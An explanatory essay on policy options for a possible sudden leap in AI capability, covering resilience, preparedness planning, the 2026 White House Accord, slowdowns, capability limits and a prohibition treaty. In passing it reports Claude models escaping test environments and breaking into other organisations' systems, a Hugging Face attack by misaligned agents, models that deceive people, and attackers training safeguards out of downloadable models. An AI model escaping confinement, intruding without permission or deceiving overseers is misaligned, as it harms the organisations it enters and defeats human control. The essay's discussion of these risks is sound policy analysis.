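Repairs, detection, stockpiles and backups take little suspicion to justify because they are worth having even if the suspicion proves wrong. Plans, assessors, reporting and verification take more, but they are preparations that can stay unused. Slowdowns, limits and prohibition take the most because they restrain AI development. A small change in design can move a measure from one group to another. For example, officials could have stockpiled the swine flu vaccine in 1976, but they decided to inject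 people with it.

### Measures worth having anyway

Old software, undetected diseases and missing backups do harm every year, even without advanced AI. A hospital that keeps a copy of its records disconnected from the network can restore them after an ordinary criminal scrambles the originals and demands payment. The copy would be just as useful if an AI agent had scrambled them.

Early detection of a disease is valuable for a similar reason. If cases double every three days, finding the outbreak two weeks sooner means responding when there are about 1/25 as many cases. This is true whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an AI-assisted design. Stockpiles of masks and medicines are less valuable in ordinary years because they expire, but a government can stop replacing them.

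Suppose a government spends $4 billion repairing the software that hospitals and water companies depend on, and the repairs prevent $3 billion of ordinary crime, leaving a net cost of $1 billion. Suppose also that a step-change would cause an average loss of $2 trillion, and that the repairs would prevent 2.5% of it, or $50 billion. The repairs then break even if the probability of a step-change is 1/50, or 2%, so a sceptic who puts it at 7.5% should pay for them. If the repairs prevented more than $4 billion of ordinary crime, even someone certain that no step-change is coming should pay for them.

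Because the repairs take years, the 2% has to be the chance that the step-change comes after they are done. But each repair protects people as soon as it is finished, so a government can gain a lot by starting with the most important systems.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, making one company's model behave well won't protect anyone from other models, and keeping capable models away from dangerous people won't work for long. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, as one defence among many. In November 2026 they announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, which plans to propose ways to make society more resilient.

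They also observe that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share the industry's belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Resilience does not depend on that belief, since it is as useful to someone who expects AI to spread slowly as to someone who expects an explosion. It helps less against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover, which is what worries those critics most.

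### Choosing which technologies come first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. Suppose a tool for designing pathogens will appear in 2030, and vaccines that work against almost any pathogen in 2033. The world would then face three especially dangerous years. Developing the vaccines three years sooner would remove that period, even if nobody managed to delay the tool.

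Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a version of this in 2023 called d/acc, for defensive acceleration. He thinks technology has usually made life better and does not want to slow it down in general. He wants people to put extra effort into technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development and software that is much harder to break into. He prefers defences that work without a central authority, because an agency powerful enough to protect everyone may also be able to dominate them.

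A new AI capability usually appears first in a few very expensive models and later becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an adaptation buffer. She thinks governments should use it to prepare, because trying to keep a capability scarce for ever would probably fail and would need intrusive controls.

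The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. If a capability first costs $100 million to train and better methods cut the cost to a third each year, it will cost $1 million after about four years. If AI doubled the pace of that progress, the cost would fall to a ninth each year and the buffer would last about two years. A step-change would therefore shorten the buffer when people needed it most. The buffer would end at once if somebody stole the weights or the developer published them. It also gives no protection from the developer's own models, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

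### When a defence also helps attackers

Protective technologies are often hard to tell from dangerous ones. A program that finds flaws in software can help thieves exploit them as well as help engineers repair them. In the repair example, suppose thieves obtained the program and did extra damage equal to 0.5% of the $2 trillion loss. The net reduction in the loss would fall from 2.5% to 2%, and the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 2.5%. If the thieves added more than 2.5%, the repair programme would do net harm in a step-change, so a stronger suspicion of one would be a reason to cancel the programme.

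In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders must build agents that attack as well as criminals' agents will, to learn which flaws criminals are most likely to exploit. Until recently, a tailored attack took so much skilled work that criminals reserved it for valuable targets. An AI agent can try thousands of small targets. If each attempt costs $2, attacking 10,000 firms costs $20,000, and ten successes worth $5,000 each would bring in $50,000. Zhuo and colleagues think developers' safeguards will not stop this, because attackers can run a downloadable model on their own computers and train the safeguards out of it.

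Zhuo and colleagues would keep these agents from becoming a danger themselves by confining them to audited practice networks and using what they find to train other agents that can only defend. Recent events suggest that confinement is the weakest part of the plan. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. A practice network for attacking agents should therefore have no physical connection to anything else.

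Defenders have some advantages, since they can read their own source code and a single repair can protect every user who installs it. But many owners are slow to install repairs. If AI makes flaws easy to find, governments may prevent more harm by paying for installation than by paying for more searches.

### Defence as an excuse for speed

A second objection to funding defences is that they make faster development look acceptable. Suppose a step-change would cause a $2 trillion loss and a defence would reduce that loss by 5%, but the confidence it creates leads companies to go faster, raising the chance of a step-change from 20% to 22%. The expected loss rises from $400 billion to $418 billion. Jones's model of growth and risk shows a milder version of this effect, because better-protected people use AI for longer and face slightly more risk in total.

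In Jones's model, people knowingly accept the extra risk and get richer in return. The objection is more serious when the people who gain from speed are not the ones who face the danger. Even then, refusing to repair hospital software would be a poor way to restrain an AI company. It would be better to judge the decision to build defences separately from the decision to go faster. A company that wants to go faster would then have to show that the defences already work, not just that someone has promised to fund them.

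### Preparation that can stay unused

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act. Governments this slow should do the slow parts of a response in advance, even when those measures do little until people need them.

Planners usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this fails when nobody knows the likelihoods. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not foresee that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Britain's national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years.

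Mengesha and colleagues ask instead what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. Imagine that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Planners do not need to know how likely that is to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order a shutdown. The method has three steps:

1. Planners collect crises of four kinds: seizures of power, loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divide each kind by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios of each kind.
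2. They rate each action a government might take against each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether officials could do it in time without special preparation, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it would do to other people.
3. They choose a rule for setting priorities. A no-regret rule favours actions that help in many scenarios without backfiring. A worst-case rule considers only the severest scenarios and favours actions that nothing else could replace.

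In a pilot, getting institutions to act together and working with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. If that result held up, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Getting institutions to act together could do that in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use could do it in 32%. Governments also could not take most of the actions in time without preparing first.

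The pilot covered only 13 of 65 possible actions, and nobody rated any of them more than twice, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the rankings as tentative. Their finding that 12 of the 13 actions were irreplaceable in some scenarios where people lose control of AI may matter more. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them worked would be 28%. Raising each to 99% would increase that chance to 89%. A government that prepared eleven of them perfectly and ignored the twelfth might have wasted its effort, so rehearsals that reveal which action isn't ready could be more useful than further work on the others.

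Suppose that plans, rehearsals and a standing team cost $200 million and would prevent 0.5% of the $2 trillion loss, but only if there was some warning. If warning comes half the time, they save an average of $5 billion in a step-change, and the break-even probability is 4%. If there is also a 10% chance that officials use the plan by mistake when no step-change is coming, at a cost of $1 billion, the break-even probability rises to about 6%. The sceptic, who puts the probability of a step-change at 7.5%, would still support these measures.

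Governments can also build the power to stop AI before they need it. In 2025 Buterin suggested building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips would keep running only if they received a fresh digital signature each week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all such chips or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off a rival's chips while keeping their own running. Building it would take years and require chipmakers' cooperation, but governments could leave it unused forever. Its main danger is that an attacker, or one of the three bodies, could stop the chips when nothing was wrong.

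### The White House Accord

The American government's main response so far belongs with these preparations. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Mascellino describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to establish:

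- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that confirms the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the accord's defensive measures serve as an excuse for developing AI quickly.

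A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to put the accord into practice. It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). If the 120 days began in mid-October, the report is due around mid-February 2027. The task force also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

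Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force's chairs and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed what they should check.

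*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards. It also describes priorities from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which include the security of downloadable models and talks with China. The American and Chinese governments have already taken a step towards such talks with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

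These measures are cheap enough to justify on a weak suspicion, and the deadlines are short. But their value depends on whether an auditor can publish bad news about the company that pays it, and the accord doesn't force a company to act on the auditor's findings. Government policy has also been unstable. Trump repealed many of the previous administration's AI safeguards within hours of taking office in 2025. When he issued an order on AI in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", as O'Brien (2026) reported. Rebuilding the staff and expertise behind a repealed rule may take years.

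### Whether safeguards make the eventual failure worse

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, question whether safeguards on AI help at all. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so it would turn a broken ankle into a fatal accident. AI may be in the same position if three premises hold:

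- A serious safety failure will happen eventually.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safeguards postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

Anyone who accepts all three premises should expect safeguards to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which an apparently sound argument leads to a very implausible conclusion, and they ask which premise people would give up.

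Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while doing damage takes no precision. Using AI to strengthen the safeguards may not help, because a temporary lapse could be disastrous even if AI were as good at protecting as at harming.

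Some people accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Others point to what people might learn from the first failure, or to the benefits AI brings before then. Cappelen and colleagues think these replies also face serious difficulties.

Suppose that without safeguards AI fails next year and does $1 trillion of damage, and that the possible damage doubles every year. A safeguard that only postpones the failure by two years raises the damage to $4 trillion. If the safeguard also has some chance of preventing the failure altogether, it reduces the expected damage only when that chance is above 75%. If people use the two years to build defences that halve the damage, the required chance falls to 50%, and it would fall further if they also held back AI's power in the meantime.

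The argument is therefore strongest against a safeguard that keeps AI running while its power grows, if nobody uses the extra time. It gives no reason to oppose backups or stockpiles, which reduce the damage of a failure whenever it comes. The first premise is also doubtful, because Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and nobody knows that such an event is inevitable. People can first learn a good deal from smaller accidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, provided that the safeguards don't hide them.

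### Slowing down

In September, Amodei proposed roughly this approach of buying time without letting AI's power grow as fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the danger would keep growing after that.

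He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

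In November Amodei added five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

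The effect of such a wait depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If a round takes three months and no work happens during the wait, adding 14 days would cut the number of rounds a year from four to about three and a half, and adding 90 days would cut it to two. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers would carry on with the older model. Anthropic's version would therefore slow progress modestly, while the legal one could undo much of the acceleration that METR reported. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect it to cost much.

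### Limits on capability

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on a limit and could pass it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

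A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Better models score lower. The measure is attractive because it is a single number, has followed training compute closely, and doesn't reach its limit as quickly as most test scores do.

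Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Two models can have the same perplexity, meaning they predict text equally well, even if a laboratory has also trained one of them, by rewarding success, to use tools and pursue a goal for days. A limit on perplexity would not restrict this second kind of training, so it might push laboratories towards the training that produces the most capable agents.

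Kaplan's objection is a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone. Combining perplexity with tests of hacking and long tasks would make the limit harder to game, though models can often recognise such tests. The proposal also leaves open who would decide whether safeguards are adequate. If each laboratory decides for itself, it can rewrite the limit under pressure, like any other company rule.

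### An international prohibition

Some people think that neither a slower pace nor a movable limit is enough. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would impose a halt, which they expect might have to last for decades.

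The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that limited the number of calculations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models that are safe enough, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

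Countries would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, an unmonitored group of 16 would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Anyone hiding a forbidden training run would therefore have to hide a large number of chips or wait a long time.

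The treaty would also restrict some research, because better methods weaken a limit on compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁴ calculations will produce a model that would have needed nine times as many at the start. Research restrictions would be much harder to verify than chip counts, because people can carry ideas in their heads. Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance, and sanctions against countries that refused. They thought in 2025 that the plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further advances could make it less effective, a warning that is more pressing after a year of faster progress.

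### The case against restraint

Scher and colleagues list many of the treaty's drawbacks themselves. It would deprive people of useful AI, cause losses for industry and financial markets, end America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

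Amodei also opposes a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A long halt would mean many more such deaths. Someone who thinks advanced AI has only a small chance of causing a disaster can reasonably oppose a halt because of those deaths, especially if it has no agreed end.

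Rivalry with China is a strong argument against the United States slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. An agreement between only the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years. Amodei wants to combine coordination with continued controls on exports of AI chips, so that democracies can slow down without losing their lead. But China may see less reason to cooperate with a plan meant to keep it behind.

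Restraint also gives power to whoever sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. Even if his concern is genuine, a limit on how fast all companies can move could protect the leader from competitors. Letting governments decide answers Karpf's objection but raises another, because a government able to find and inspect every large computer could use that ability for other purposes.

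The disagreements that matter most for a slowdown are over how large the loss would be and how much of it a slowdown would prevent. Suppose a one-year slowdown costs $300 billion in lost benefits and would prevent 20% of the $2 trillion loss, or $400 billion. The break-even probability is 75%, too high even for someone who thinks a step-change is as likely as not. If the loss were $10 trillion, the slowdown would save $2 trillion and the break-even probability would fall to 15%. But if rivals carried on and the slowdown prevented only 5% of that $10 trillion, the break-even probability would be 60%. At a loss of $500 billion, roughly the scale of Amodei's internet attack, the slowdown would save only $100 billion and would never be worth its cost, so the case for it has to rest on the larger dangers he expects to follow.

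A slowdown also costs more if the suspicion is right and AI was about to advance quickly than if progress would have been ordinary. If it cost $300 billion with a step-change and $100 billion without one, the break-even probability in the $2 trillion case would fall from 75% to 50%.

Two people who both put the chance of a step-change at 50% can therefore disagree about a slowdown because they expect different losses or trust rivals to different degrees. Better verification might help resolve this disagreement, because a country gives up less by slowing down when it can confirm that its rivals have slowed down too. Better forecasts of AI would not resolve it. Scher and colleagues describe stages by which their proposed treaty could be built up to. If the early stages only located chips and tested inspection methods, people could support them on a much weaker suspicion than the prohibition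 needs.
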